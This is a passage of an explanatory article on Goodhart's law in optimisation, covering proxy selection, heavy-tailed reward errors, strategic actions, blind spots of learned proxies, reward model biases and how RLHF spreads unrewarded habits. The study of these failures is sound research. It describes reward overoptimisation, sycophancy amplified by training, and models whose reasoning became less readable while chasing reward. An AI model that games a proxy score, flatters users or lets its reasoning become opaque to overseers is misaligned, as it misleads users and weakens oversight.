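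| Reference distribution | Change in m | Change in h | Change in V |
|---|---|---|---|
| m and h have correlation 0.5 | +3.24 | +1.62 | +4.86 |
| m and h are independent | +3.24 | 0 | +3.24 |
| m and h have correlation −0.5 | +3.24 | −1.62 | +1.62 |
| V and h are independent | +4.58 | −2.29 | +2.29 |

The true utility V rises in every row, even where h falls. Selection reduces V only if h falls by more than one unit for every unit m rises, which requires ρσₕ/σₘ to be below −1. For example, with a correlation of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 3 for h, h would fall by 4.86 and V by 1.62.

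When V and h are independent and normal, the slope is −σₕ²/(σ_V² + σₕ²), where σ_V is the standard deviation of V. This is always above −1, so harder selection always helps. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive an equivalent result, that selection raises the true reward and the error in proportion to their variances. They conclude that noise of this kind cannot explain why the true reward eventually fell in their experiments with language models.

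The second assumption suits a faulty instrument better than an omitted feature. A thermometer's error has no obvious connection with the true temperature. But if m is the number of papers a department publishes and h is their significance, the assumption would mean that departments with more significant papers are no better overall, because they publish fewer of them. Some departments may trade quantity for significance in this way. Others have talented staff who do well on both, and then m and h are positively correlated.

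A positive correlation in ordinary data isn't enough either, because the relationship may weaken or reverse at extreme values. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length, which may indicate quality among typical answers but not among very long ones. Suppose m is standard normal and h = m − m²/4, which gives a correlation of 0.94. The average h is −0.25 without selection. For the sample with the highest m, it is about 0.93 out of 50 samples, about 0.58 out of 1,000 and about −1.07 out of a million. It falls because strong selection reaches values of m that the reference distribution almost never produces, where h decreases as m increases. The distribution of h given m stays the same throughout.

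### Errors with heavy tails

The formula for p* also requires Z to be finite, which it isn't for some distributions. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every decaying exponential function of x, as 1/x³ does. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a proxy V + X, where X is the error. In our notation, the proxy is m and the error is −h, so if X has a heavy upper tail, h occasionally takes extremely low values.

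If the proxy is heavy-tailed under the reference distribution, an optimiser can provably raise its average by any amount while keeping the KL divergence arbitrarily small, by making extremely high scores slightly less rare. Suppose the proxy exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion draws. Raising their total probability to 1 per cent increases the average score by about 15 and requires a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of scores above a million to 0.001 per cent gives the same increase with 0.0003 nats. If the proxy were normally distributed with unit variance, an increase of 15 would require about 112 nats.

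If the proxy is heavy-tailed, no value of β makes the penalty effective, and the objective has no maximum. If the true utility is light-tailed, its average can't rise much when the divergence is small. The proxy score can therefore grow without limit while the true utility stays close to where it began. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They add that a penalised objective doesn't guarantee this outcome, since other solutions with large divergences also score very highly, and the training process determines which solution a system reaches.

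They get a similar result for a plain cut-off, where the optimiser accepts any outcome that scores at least t. Let V be standard normal and independent of X.

| | X is standard normal | X exceeds x with probability 1/x³ |
|---|---|---|
| Average V when V + X ≥ 20 | about 10 | about 0.15 |
| Average V when V + X ≥ 100 | about 50 | about 0.03 |

With normal errors, a total of 20 is most likely to come from V and X contributing about 10 each. With heavy-tailed errors, an X above 20 occurs once in 8,000 draws, while a V of even 10 practically never occurs, so almost every accepted outcome scores high because of the error. The ignored component h then averages about −30, far outside its usual range, but the true utility ends slightly above its starting average of 0. "Catastrophic" means the loss of any benefit from optimisation. On its own, the theorem doesn't imply that people end up worse off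 than before.

Light tails help only under further assumptions. Kwa and colleagues prove that V grows without limit as the cut-off rises if X is independent of V and its tail is light enough, and they warn that weaker conditions which look sufficient often fail. In their counterexample, V is standard normal. X is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise, so the error averages zero at every level of V. Yet almost all outcomes with a very high score have a V between −1 and 1, since only those outcomes have any error to lift them. However high the cut-off, the average V stays bounded. (They put its limit at 0, but it should be 1, because outcomes with V near 1 need the smallest error to pass.)

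Kwa and colleagues examined whether two openly available reward models have heavy-tailed scores. Starling 7B-alpha's scores were roughly normal on text written by a language model. On random text, the smaller model's scores were also roughly normal, while Starling's were ambiguous. They then searched for inputs with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best one 1 per cent of the time would be about 13 nats from the language model's normal behaviour and gain only about 0.02 in average score. This is evidence against heavy tails in these two models, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors in real reward models are light-tailed but depend on the true utility, which would explain why optimisation can still go wrong.

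### Changing the world instead of selecting from it

A preserved p(h | m) protects people only while the optimiser selects from existing cases. Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020), in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, illustrate this with car insurance. Minivan drivers tend to be careful, often because they are parents, so an insurer that looks for minivan drivers among existing motorists will find careful customers. But if it offers a discount for minivans and other people buy one to get it, their driving doesn't improve, because the correlation between minivans and careful driving came from who owned them.

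Other actions do change the ignored feature. In the same example, the insurer cannot observe how carefully customers drive. A person who buys a new car drives more carefully to protect the investment, so a discount for owning one makes customers safer. Learning to ride a motorcycle improves a person's understanding of other road users but also makes them more reckless. A discount for a motorcycle licence therefore increases accidents, even though the licence would reduce them if the driver's level of care stayed the same.

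Shavit and colleagues describe such cases with a matrix of effects, following an earlier model by Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* If s₀ is the initial list of features and a the list of effort on each action, the features become

s = s₀ + Ma.

Each row of M gives the effects of all actions on one feature, and each column gives the effects of one action on all features. The optimiser can change features only by combining actions, and an action usually changes several features at once.

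Let w list the proxy's weights, with a zero for each ignored feature, and limit the optimiser to effort vectors of length at most 1. The proxy gains w·Ma, which equals (Mᵀw)·a. This is highest when a points in the same direction as Mᵀw and has length 1, so the features change by

MMᵀw / |Mᵀw|.

(Shavit and colleagues use a quadratic cost of effort instead of a limit, which changes the length of a but not its direction.) Each ignored feature therefore changes in proportion to its row of MMᵀ multiplied by the proxy's weights. If the proxy contains only one feature, the sign of the change depends on whether the two features' rows of M point in broadly the same direction. If the rows are perpendicular, the ignored feature does not change.

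In an example with two features and two actions, M has the rows (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the proxy is the first feature. The optimiser puts all its effort into the first action, which raises the measured feature by 1 and the ignored one by 0.8. If the true utility is the sum of both features, it rises by 1.8. Optimising the true utility directly would have raised it by 1.90, so leaving out the second feature reduces the gain only slightly.

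Now the optimiser finds a third action, which raises the measured feature by 3 and lowers the ignored one by 5 per unit of effort. The rows of M become (1, 0, 3) and (0.8, 0.6, −5). Most of the effort goes to the new action. The measured feature rises by about 3.16, the ignored one falls by about 4.49, and true utility falls by about 1.33.

### How much omission is tolerable

Critics of the resource theorem use such cases to argue that the harm from a proxy depends on the optimiser's abilities as well as on the proxy. Separating features that normally go together is hard, and harder still when the proxy covers more of what people value. A weak optimiser can therefore work safely with a fairly crude proxy, while a stronger one needs a more accurate proxy. On this view, the outcome depends on whether proxies keep pace with the systems that optimise them.

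In the example, we can vary the optimiser's ability by scaling the third action. At a strength of 0.2, a unit of effort on that action has the effects (0.6, −1).

| Strength of third action | Change in measured feature | Change in ignored feature | Change in true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | +0.80 | +1.80 |
| 0.2 | +1.17 | +0.17 | +1.34 |
| 0.4 | +1.56 | −1.02 | +0.54 |
| 0.6 | +2.06 | −2.23 | −0.17 |
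| 1 | +3.16 | −4.49 | −1.33 |

The ignored feature starts to decline at a strength of about 0.23, and the true utility falls below its starting value at about 0.55. The proxy score rises throughout, so someone watching only the score would notice neither change.

The weight the proxy must give the second feature to avoid harm depends on which actions are available. Let the proxy be s₁ + w·s₂ and the true utility be s₁ + s₂. With only the first two actions, the true utility rises for any w above −1, including negative weights that mildly penalize the second feature. Once the third action is available at full strength, w must be at least 0.36 to keep the true utility from falling, and at least 0.55 to keep the second feature from falling. Leaving the second feature out of the proxy, which was harmless with two actions, therefore lowers the true utility with three.

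Measuring more features helps as long as they capture the effects of all the available actions. Suppose there are two actions and the proxy covers two features, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). An ignored feature with the row (0.8, 0.6) must change by 0.8 times the change in the first plus 0.6 times the change in the second, so it rises whenever both measured features rise. A new action can break this link by raising both measured features while lowering the ignored one.

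Some experiments support the idea that ability matters. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan and colleagues (2022) found that more capable reinforcement-learning agents typically obtained higher proxy rewards and lower true rewards. In some environments, the true reward dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold. By contrast, Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the true reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both. However, two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The result in the example above also changed because of new kinds of action, which a larger model doesn't necessarily discover.

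Critics also correctly point out that the theorem assumes competition for resources and doesn't show how common it is. But omitting a feature can still be unsafe without competition. The third action lowered the ignored feature without saving any effort. The optimiser used that action because it was the most effective way to raise the measured feature, and the loss was a side effect. An action with the effects (3, 5) would have scored equally well on the measured feature and would have helped the ignored one.

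A more pessimistic reply is that proxies can fall behind in many more ways than they can keep up, so anyone who expects a good outcome has to explain why it is likely. But we can conclude little from the number of ways without knowing how probable each one is. In the example, the outcome depends on which actions the optimiser discovers, and a designer who doesn't know M can't predict that.

Shavit and colleagues show that a designer who can observe true outcomes can learn enough about M by publishing a series of scoring rules, seeing how average outcomes respond to each, and combining the results. When all three actions are available and only the first feature is visible, the best rule penalises that feature, which would reduce it by 3.16 and raise the invisible one by 4.49.

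### Trade-offs near the limit of what is feasible

The forum post *Constructing Goodhart* (johnswentworth, 2019) asks why people see Goodhart's law so often when simple models struggle to produce it. Its example is the old story of Soviet nail factories that managers judged by the number of nails, so the factories made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The value of the output depends on the nails' number, size and strength. The number is a good guide to how many machines to buy, because buying more machines affects only the number. But it can be a misleading guide to the shape of the mould, which affects both number and size.

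According to the post, there may be no conflict at first even for the mould. A factory with a randomly chosen mould is as likely to make nails that are too big as nails that are too small. If the nails are too big, a smaller mould increases their number and brings them closer to the right size. Similarly, if the entries of M in the action model are random and average zero, the rows of the measured and ignored features are as likely to point in similar directions as in opposite ones. With 100 actions, the two rows are also nearly perpendicular, so the ignored feature typically moves only about a tenth as far as it would if the optimiser targeted it directly.

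Conflict becomes likely once a system has used up the easy improvements. Everyone in a factory will agree to a change that makes more nails, or better ones, and has no disadvantage. According to the post, most real systems are therefore probably near the Pareto frontier, where raising one feature requires lowering another. Optimising a proxy from there has to harm at least one other objective, but the post's conclusion that it will definitely harm all of them is too strong. A smaller mould, for example, might leave the strength of the nails unchanged. The true value also need not fall immediately. A perfectionist factory may be making too few nails, and pressure to make more would then be an improvement until it went too far.

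An exchange in the comments produced a compact version, in which the true utility is x + y, the proxy is x, and the feasible states satisfy x² + y² ≤ 2. Optimizing the proxy from a point well inside this disc first raises the true utility and then lowers it, as in the recommender example. If optimization starts at (1, 1), the point on the edge where the true utility is highest, the true utility falls immediately.

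Whether optimising one feature raises a positively linked one also depends on the starting point. With the rows (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), optimising the first feature raised the second by 0.8. Suppose that managers had already used the two actions to maximise the sum of the features. Both features would then be about 0.95 above their original levels. If the managers switched to maximising only the first feature, it would rise to 1 and the second would fall to 0.8. The second would fall because the new objective shifts effort away from the action that helps only that feature, even though both actions still help it.

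## Proxies learned from data and the directions the data never varied

When a program learns a proxy from examples, the examples determine part of what the proxy depends on, and the training procedure determines the rest. Nobody chooses the projection, unlike at the university, where somebody chose to count publications.

Suppose a program fits a linear score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ to examples whose correct value is y = 2x₁, and x₂ is 0 in every example. Then w₂ has no effect on the errors, so gradient descent never changes it. From the starting weights (0.1, 0.7), the program ends at (2, 0.7). This score fits every example perfectly, but it also rises by 0.7 per unit of x₂, only because w₂ started at 0.7. Raising x₂ from 0 to 100 adds 70 to the score, as much as raising x₁ by 35.

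A program that starts with weights (0, 0) ends at (2, 0), and slight weight decay leads to almost the same weights from any start. The score with weights (2, 0) also fits every example, but it ignores x₂.

The same gap in the data can therefore produce two opposite faults: groundless sensitivity, where the proxy responds to a component about which the data contain no evidence, and blindness, where it doesn't respond to a component that matters. If the true utility is 2x₁, the weights (2, 0) are exactly right. If it is 2x₁ + x₂, those weights are blind to x₂, and (2, 0.7) happens to be closer. If it is 2x₁ − x₂, moving x₂ from 0 to 100 raises the score under (2, 0.7) by 70 points and lowers the true utility by 100. Testing on new examples from the same source can't distinguish these cases, because x₂ is 0 there too.

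Under a blind proxy, x₂ behaves like the ignored components in the earlier sections. It falls to its lower bound if it competes for resources, and otherwise it may not change. Groundless sensitivity pushes x₂ to an extreme even if it doesn't compete for resources. A random starting weight is as likely to push it down as up.

Few real features are perfectly constant. If x₂ varied independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and x₁ with a standard deviation of 1, gradient descent would eventually correct w₂, but 10,000 times more slowly than w₁. A program that stopped once its errors were small would leave w₂ at about 0.7.

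### Groundless sensitivity in neural networks

Neural networks that classify images are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes, often invisible to people, that alter the network's answer. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, trace some of this vulnerability to directions missing from the data. They study a network with d inputs and m neurons,

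N(x) = u₁·max(0, w₁·x) + … + uₘ·max(0, wₘ·x),

where each wᵢ is now a list of d weights and the sign of N(x) gives the class. Gradient descent trains these lists from random normal values with variance 1/d, while each uᵢ keeps its initial value of 1/√m or −1/√m. All the training data lie in a subspace that leaves out ℓ of the d dimensions.

The part of each wᵢ in the missing directions keeps its random initial value, just as w₂ stayed at 0.7. A neuron is active if its input is not negative. If k of the m neurons are active at some point x in the data subspace, the gradient of N in the missing directions has a length of at least

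√(kℓ / (2md)),

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). If half the neurons are active and half the dimensions are missing, this is about 0.35 for a network of any size.

A steep gradient alone doesn't prove that the answer can change, because neurons switch on and off as the input moves. A second theorem shows that a change in the missing directions reverses the network's answer, and that its length need be no more than

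8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ),

where k′ is the number of active neurons that favour the other class. The same direction works for every point in the data subspace, apart from its sign. For example, take a million inputs, half of them missing dimensions, and 500 neurons, a quarter of which are active and favour the other class. If N(x) is 1, a change of length 64 is enough, whereas an input whose coordinates are all about 1 has length 1,000.

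The second theorem requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)·log(m²d), which allows at most three neurons for images with 784 pixels. Melamed and colleagues call this requirement a limitation of their proof technique, and the evidence for networks of ordinary size comes from their experiments. They trained three-layer networks on two datasets with 784 inputs, one of random points on a sphere in 28 dimensions and one of handwritten digits compressed to 32 dimensions. Smaller initial weights in the first layer made the networks harder to fool with changes outside the data subspace, but had almost no effect on how easily changes within it fooled them.

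The theory predicts this. If the initial weights have standard deviation β, the gradient in the missing directions is at most β√(2kℓ/m). Reducing β from the standard 1/√d to 1/(d√2) therefore limits the gradient to 1/√d. Weight decay has the same effect over time, because each step multiplies the untrained part of the weights by 1 − ηλ. With ηλ = 0.001 and 784 inputs, about 3,700 steps are enough to reach that limit. Both remedies make the network nearly insensitive to changes in the missing directions, which is desirable only if nothing important varies there.

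The theorems assume that the data don't vary at all in the missing directions. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 3,072 numbers each, 98 dimensions contain 90 per cent of the variance. The data still vary a little in the remaining dimensions, so training changes the weights there. Whether similar results hold for data on curved surfaces is an open problem.

*If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) includes a lemma showing that the influence of the initial weights fades as training continues if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction. In the example with x₂ always at 0, the loss is flat along w₂, so the lemma doesn't apply unless something like weight decay adds curvature.

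The same problem can arise between the layers of a network. *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (2026) points out that later layers train only on the patterns of activity that earlier layers produce, so their response to any other pattern is "essentially undefined". In its experiment with an image network, however, training increasingly concentrated the network's sensitivity in the directions that varied.

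Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, calculate how much groundless sensitivity costs when a learned score selects the best of N answers from a language model. In their linear model, answers are normally distributed, and the score matches the true reward in some directions but has arbitrary weights in the others. If the two parts vary independently, the chosen answer achieves on average a fraction

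1 / √(1 + q²)

of the true reward of the best answer among the N. Here q is the standard deviation of the groundless part of the score divided by that of the true reward. For the weights (2, 0.7) and a true utility of 2x₁, the fraction is 94 per cent if both features have a standard deviation of 1, and 27 per cent if that of x₂ is 10.

This fraction doesn't depend on N, so in the linear model the true reward keeps rising as N grows. It eventually fell in experiments by Yu and colleagues, who used a small Llama model to answer school mathematics problems and a reward model to choose among its answers. Accuracy peaked at 79.3 per cent and fell to 71.5 per cent with 512 answers to choose from. Their linear model explains why some selection is wasted, but not why accuracy fell. Gao and colleagues found the same for independent normal errors.

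### Blindness in neural networks

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) looked for changes to an image that matter to people but leave a network's output the same. They built an invertible network, which turns an image into an equally long list of numbers from which the image can be recovered. The network classifies ImageNet photographs using only 1,000 of these numbers, one for each class, so the rest of the list is an explicit example of an ignored component.

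They combined the 1,000 class numbers from one image with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 class scores as the first. Poor accuracy doesn't explain this, since the network made errors on 29.5 per cent of ordinary test images, compared with 28.7 per cent for VGG19, a standard network. A gradient search also produced such pictures for ResNet152, a standard network that isn't invertible.

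In another experiment, they added a single pixel to images of handwritten digits, in a position that depended on the digit. A standard network made no errors in training but misclassified 73.8 per cent of test images without the pixel. In a second version, each digit had its own kind of background texture in training and a random one in testing. The error rate was 87.8 per cent, close to the 90 per cent expected from guessing.

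The shape of the digits varied in both training sets, but never separately from the added clue. In the linear example, this would correspond to x₂ (the clue) always equaling x₁ (the shape), so that x₁ − x₂ never varies. Gradient descent from (0, 0) then gives the weights (1, 1), and from (0.1, 0.7) it gives (0.7, 1.3). Both scores fit y = 2x₁ perfectly on this data, but both also rise when only x₂ increases, even though y depends only on x₁.

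Jacobsen and colleagues attribute much of the problem to cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which does not reward a network for using the digit's shape once the clue predicts the class. They added a second classifier that tries to predict the class from the ignored numbers, and trained the network to make it fail. In their invertible network, this reduced the error rate from 57.1 to 34.7 per cent without the pixel and from 73.7 to 60.0 per cent with random textures. The data were the same, so the choice of loss explains part of the network's failure to use shape.

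Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested whether people are insensitive to the same changes in input as networks are. They recorded a network's activity at a chosen stage in response to a natural image or a spoken word. They then used gradient descent to adjust random noise until it produced nearly the same activity. They call the result a model metamer, after metamers in colour vision, which are physically different colours that look identical to people.

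About 20 people took part in each experiment. They sorted images into 16 categories or picked the word they heard from a list of 793. For all ten standard image networks and both speech networks, people recognised fewer metamers from later stages than from earlier ones. At the latest stages of the image networks, recognition was close to the 6.25 per cent expected by chance. The same happened with networks trained without category labels.

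The metamers look like noise partly because the search starts from noise and tends to leave unchanged whatever doesn't affect the network's activity. The experiment shows that the network responds to certain noise-like inputs as it does to photographs. It doesn't show that the network makes mistakes on ordinary photographs, and the danger arises when an optimiser can produce those noise-like inputs.

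*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms that metamers from the late layers of single networks are unrecognisable, and extends the tests to a vision transformer, a newer type of network. Metamers that match several networks at once are easier to recognise, which suggests that many blind spots are specific to individual networks. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) uses a gradient-free search for images that a network treats as equivalent. For the late layers of standard networks, the search found images that differ more from the original than metamers do, but that other networks classify much more easily. The search method therefore partly determines how strange a blind spot looks.

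Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimate how large these blind spots are. They consider all inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90 per cent confidence, and sample this region by gradient ascent from random noise. They then measure how many directions the samples spread out in, using the participation ratio

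(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²),

where D is the number of inputs and the λs are the variances along the samples' principal axes. For a standard network trained on CIFAR-10, the ratio is about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For natural photographs of one class, it is about 10, and another method gives about 20.

This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between networks and people. The figures of 10 and 20 describe photographs, but people also recognise a cat when a little noise alters its picture in any of the 3,072 directions. Even so, people wouldn't call the sampled noise images cats.

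According to Salvatore and colleagues, this insensitivity also makes networks sensitive to changes that shouldn't matter. If a network classifies inputs from almost every part of the input space as cats, then any picture of a dog is close to one of those inputs, and a small change can make the network classify it as a cat. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional class regions were more robust to small changes, but even the most robust ones accepted far too many inputs.

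Training a network against small changes to its input may have mixed effects on what it ignores. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that such training makes networks more likely to miss small changes that alter the meaning of an image. Feather and colleagues found that it makes metamers easier for people to recognise, though they remain harder to recognise than natural images. These findings are compatible because Jacobsen's concerns images close to the original, while metamers can differ from the original in any way the network ignores. Among 25 networks with this kind of training, robustness did not significantly predict how recognisable the metamers were.

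### What a reward model's single direction means

In the usual design of a reward model, a language model first turns the prompt and response into a hidden state h, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. As *HARVE* (2026) describes, the final layer then computes the score as

r = w·h,

where w is a fixed list of weights. The score depends on h only through its component along w. If h has 4,096 numbers, there are 4,095 independent directions in which it can change without affecting the score.

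The reward model's score can still depend on many qualities of the text, because the earlier layers that compute h can combine them into the one direction that the score uses. Suppose that c is the correctness of a response, s is its style, and h = (c + s, c − s). With w = (1, 0), the score is c + s, which depends on both qualities. The score ignores c − s, the balance between them, so it doesn't change if a response gains a point of style and loses a point of correctness. To find out what a reward model overlooks, researchers have to change texts and observe the scores, because they can't learn this by counting directions in h.

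But the structure does show that a reward model can represent something without using it. If c and s were in separate directions and w pointed only along s, a researcher could read correctness perfectly from the hidden state even though correctness had no effect on the score.

Reward models usually learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt. In the Bradley–Terry model, which *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) gives as the standard formulation, the probability that people prefer response a to response b is

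p = σ(r_a − r_b),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Adding a constant to the scores of all responses to one prompt doesn't change any of these probabilities, so the data leave that constant undetermined. This is harmless if the score only ranks responses to the same prompt.

A more serious gap follows from the gradient. If people preferred a, the training loss is −log p, and its gradient with respect to w is

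−(1 − p)·(h_a − h_b).

Every step therefore moves w along the difference between two hidden states. If the hidden states of the preferred and rejected responses never differ in some direction, w's component in that direction keeps its starting value, as in the theorem on missing dimensions. This holds exactly only while h stays fixed. Training usually changes the earlier layers too, so what a direction represents can change during training.

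### What reward models over-weight and miss

Length is the best-known example of a feature that gets rewarded in place of quality. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), the responses people choose in preference datasets tend to be longer than those they reject, so a reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a short correct answer (averaging about 171 words), a wrong answer (about 184) and a wordy correct answer (about 477). An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance at choosing the short correct answers over the wrong ones, but usually preferred the wordy correct answers to the wrong ones. Several newer models instead sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a wordy correct one. Their developers had selected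 the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

Removing length entirely can also cause errors, because people sometimes want a longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2025 result by Bu and colleagues on two methods that reduce the link between score and length. In effect, both methods went from giving length too much weight to ignoring it. They lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts for which people preferred the longer response.

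Style causes similar errors. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) finds that reward models and language models used as judges prefer the more structured of two responses 89.5 per cent of the time and the wordier one 60.1 per cent of the time. People may also like structure, so these figures alone don't show a fault. Disagreement with people is stronger evidence, and the models disagreed with the majority of human judges in 39.4 per cent of comparisons across all the biases tested, and in over half of those involving vagueness or jargon.

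Fein and colleagues also found that hedging lowers scores. When they began a correct answer with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure", the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6 per cent on average. All five models also gave higher scores to plainly stated wrong answers than to hedged wrong ones. Nadaf's contrary result for Skywork came from only two pairs of texts. The five models' scores were also affected by whether a response resembled the style of particular language models.

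Some of these biases lie mainly along one direction of the hidden state. Fein and colleagues estimated such a direction p by averaging the difference between hidden states for hedged and plain answers, then replaced each hidden state h with h − (p·h)p, where p has length 1. This reduced the bias against hedging. It also worked for length and for the position of an answer in a list. The method worked poorly for model style and for flattery of the user's opinions, which seem to involve more complicated combinations of features.

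Reward models also react to changes that should make no difference. *reWordBench* (2025) rewrites prompts and responses in ways meant to preserve their meaning or ranking, for example by paraphrasing them. The accuracy of leading reward models fell substantially, sometimes to significantly below chance. A model that simply couldn't detect quality would score near chance, so at least some of these models must have responded to the rewriting itself. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) notes that some of the benchmark's 28 kinds of rewriting may not preserve the meaning perfectly, which could explain some of the lost accuracy.

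It is harder to establish how well reward models recognise factual errors. The factual accuracy test in *RewardBench 2* (2025) includes wrong answers that language models produced naturally and others they produced when told to include subtle errors. Reward models had more trouble with the natural errors, so a high score on planted errors may overstate how well a reward model detects the mistakes that matter in use. The labels are also imperfect, since language models judged which answers were accurate. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examined 20 items it had flagged as suspicious in this test and judged about half to be mislabelled. Because of that selection, the proportion is a poor guide to the error rate in the whole test.

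Even scores designed for factual accuracy can measure something else. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compares several of them with independent benchmarks. The FAITH score rewards brevity. The FactGRPO score has separate terms for truth and relevance, but the first outweighs the second, so a model can gain points with true but off-topic statements. Part of the KnowRL score looks up Wikipedia pages by title, so it does nothing for ordinary questions, which have no title. Both FAITH and KnowRL rated answers from a model trained with another method, FLAME, higher than the original model's answers, but none of the benchmarks did.

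The preference data may contain enough evidence about correctness even when a reward model relies on style. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) reweighted the pairs in a reward model's training data without adding new ones. Accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points on the hard part of RM-Bench, where style favours the wrong answer, and overall accuracy stayed the same. The new weights also helped smaller and larger models in the same family. But the reward model got worse on one group of safety questions, a loss that Wang and colleagues traced to a small class of training pairs.

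## What happens to unrewarded qualities when language models are trained

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, a reward model or a simple program scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. A reward model that relies on style can score a wrong answer highly, but these errors don't by themselves show how the language model will behave after training. To learn what happens to a quality the score leaves out, researchers have to measure it separately before and after training. Some unrewarded qualities decline, some barely change, and some improve along with the rewarded one.

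### How selection spreads an unrewarded habit

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses training as a reweighting of the answers that a model already gives. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.) This is the same Boltzmann reweighting that left the distribution of h given m unchanged. Suppose that a share p of the model's answers to a prompt agree with a mistake the user has made. Let A₁ be the average of e^(k·r) over these answers and A₀ its average over the rest, where r is the reward and k the optimiser's power. The share then changes by

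p(1 − p)(A₁ − A₀) / (pA₁ + (1 − p)A₀).

Sycophancy spreads if sycophantic answers get a higher average reward (A₁) than other answers (A₀), whether or not anyone meant to reward it. For small k, the share of sycophantic answers, p, changes by roughly k·p(1 − p)(A₁ − A₀). For the same difference in reward, a habit that appears in half of all answers therefore spreads or fades about 25 times as fast as one that appears in 1 per cent of them, and a habit that never appears can't spread this way.

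At higher power, average rewards can fail to predict which qualities become more common. Suppose every ordinary answer scores 1, while nine in ten sycophantic answers score 0 and the tenth scores 3. The sycophantic answers average only 0.3, and at k = 0.5 they become rarer. At k = 1 they become more common than they were originally, because the growth in those scoring 3 exceeds the decline in those scoring 0. This reversal can't happen if right answers score 1 and wrong ones score 0, because a habit then spreads whenever answers that show it are right more often than those that don't.

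Suppose a model mixes two languages in 10 per cent of its answers, and 50 per cent of the mixed answers are right, compared with 40 per cent of the others. Keeping only the right answers raises the share of mixed ones to about 12 per cent, and reweighting can't raise it further. But training changes weights that the model uses for every question, so a habit can carry over to new questions. If it carried over completely, each round of new questions would multiply the odds of mixing by 1.25, and ten rounds would raise the share from 10 to about 51 per cent.

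### Readable reasoning

The Chinese company DeepSeek observed such a habit in a reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two related models, R1-Zero and R1. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, which had learned only to continue text. The reward gave equal weight to a correct final answer and to putting the reasoning between the required tags. R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

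R1-Zero's reward did not depend on whether a person could follow its reasoning, which was hard to read and occasionally switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek suggests that the mixing comes from the base model's training text, which was mostly in those two languages. Readability deteriorated but was not lost entirely, since completely unreadable reasoning would have mixed languages more than occasionally.

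DeepSeek penalised departures from a reference model, which should slow such changes. But the penalty was weak, with a coefficient of 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference with the current model every 400 steps. The penalty therefore limited how fast the model changed much more than how far it could move from its starting point over the 10,400 steps of training.

For R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language. It compared training with and without this reward and found that it slightly lowered performance. This comparison is more informative than comparing R1-Zero with R1, because those models differed in other ways too. R1 first learned from thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, and DeepSeek later filtered mixed-language reasoning out of the data for a further round of training.

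The cost in performance helps to explain why readability declined. If rewarding a neglected quality costs nothing in the rewarded one, then the quality had merely drifted, and the model gained nothing from the loss. If it does cost something, the model was to some extent trading one for the other. In DeepSeek's case the trade was a poor one from a reader's point of view, since a small gain in performance came with text that was harder to follow. (Part of the cost might also come from the difficulty of learning two things at once, in which case the two qualities compete during training but not necessarily in the finished model.)

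*Think Natively* (2025) reports a much larger effect in M-Thinker-1.5B, a small model for reasoning in several languages. When the researchers removed the reward for language consistency from its training, the model became more accurate than the full version but answered every question in English. Language consistency, now unrewarded, was lost completely for users who asked in other languages. Training probably favored the switch because small models tend to reason better in English.

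R1's language reward also had a gap. DeepSeek optimised R1 for Chinese and English, and warns that it may reason and answer in English when a user writes in another language.

### Abilities that held up or improved

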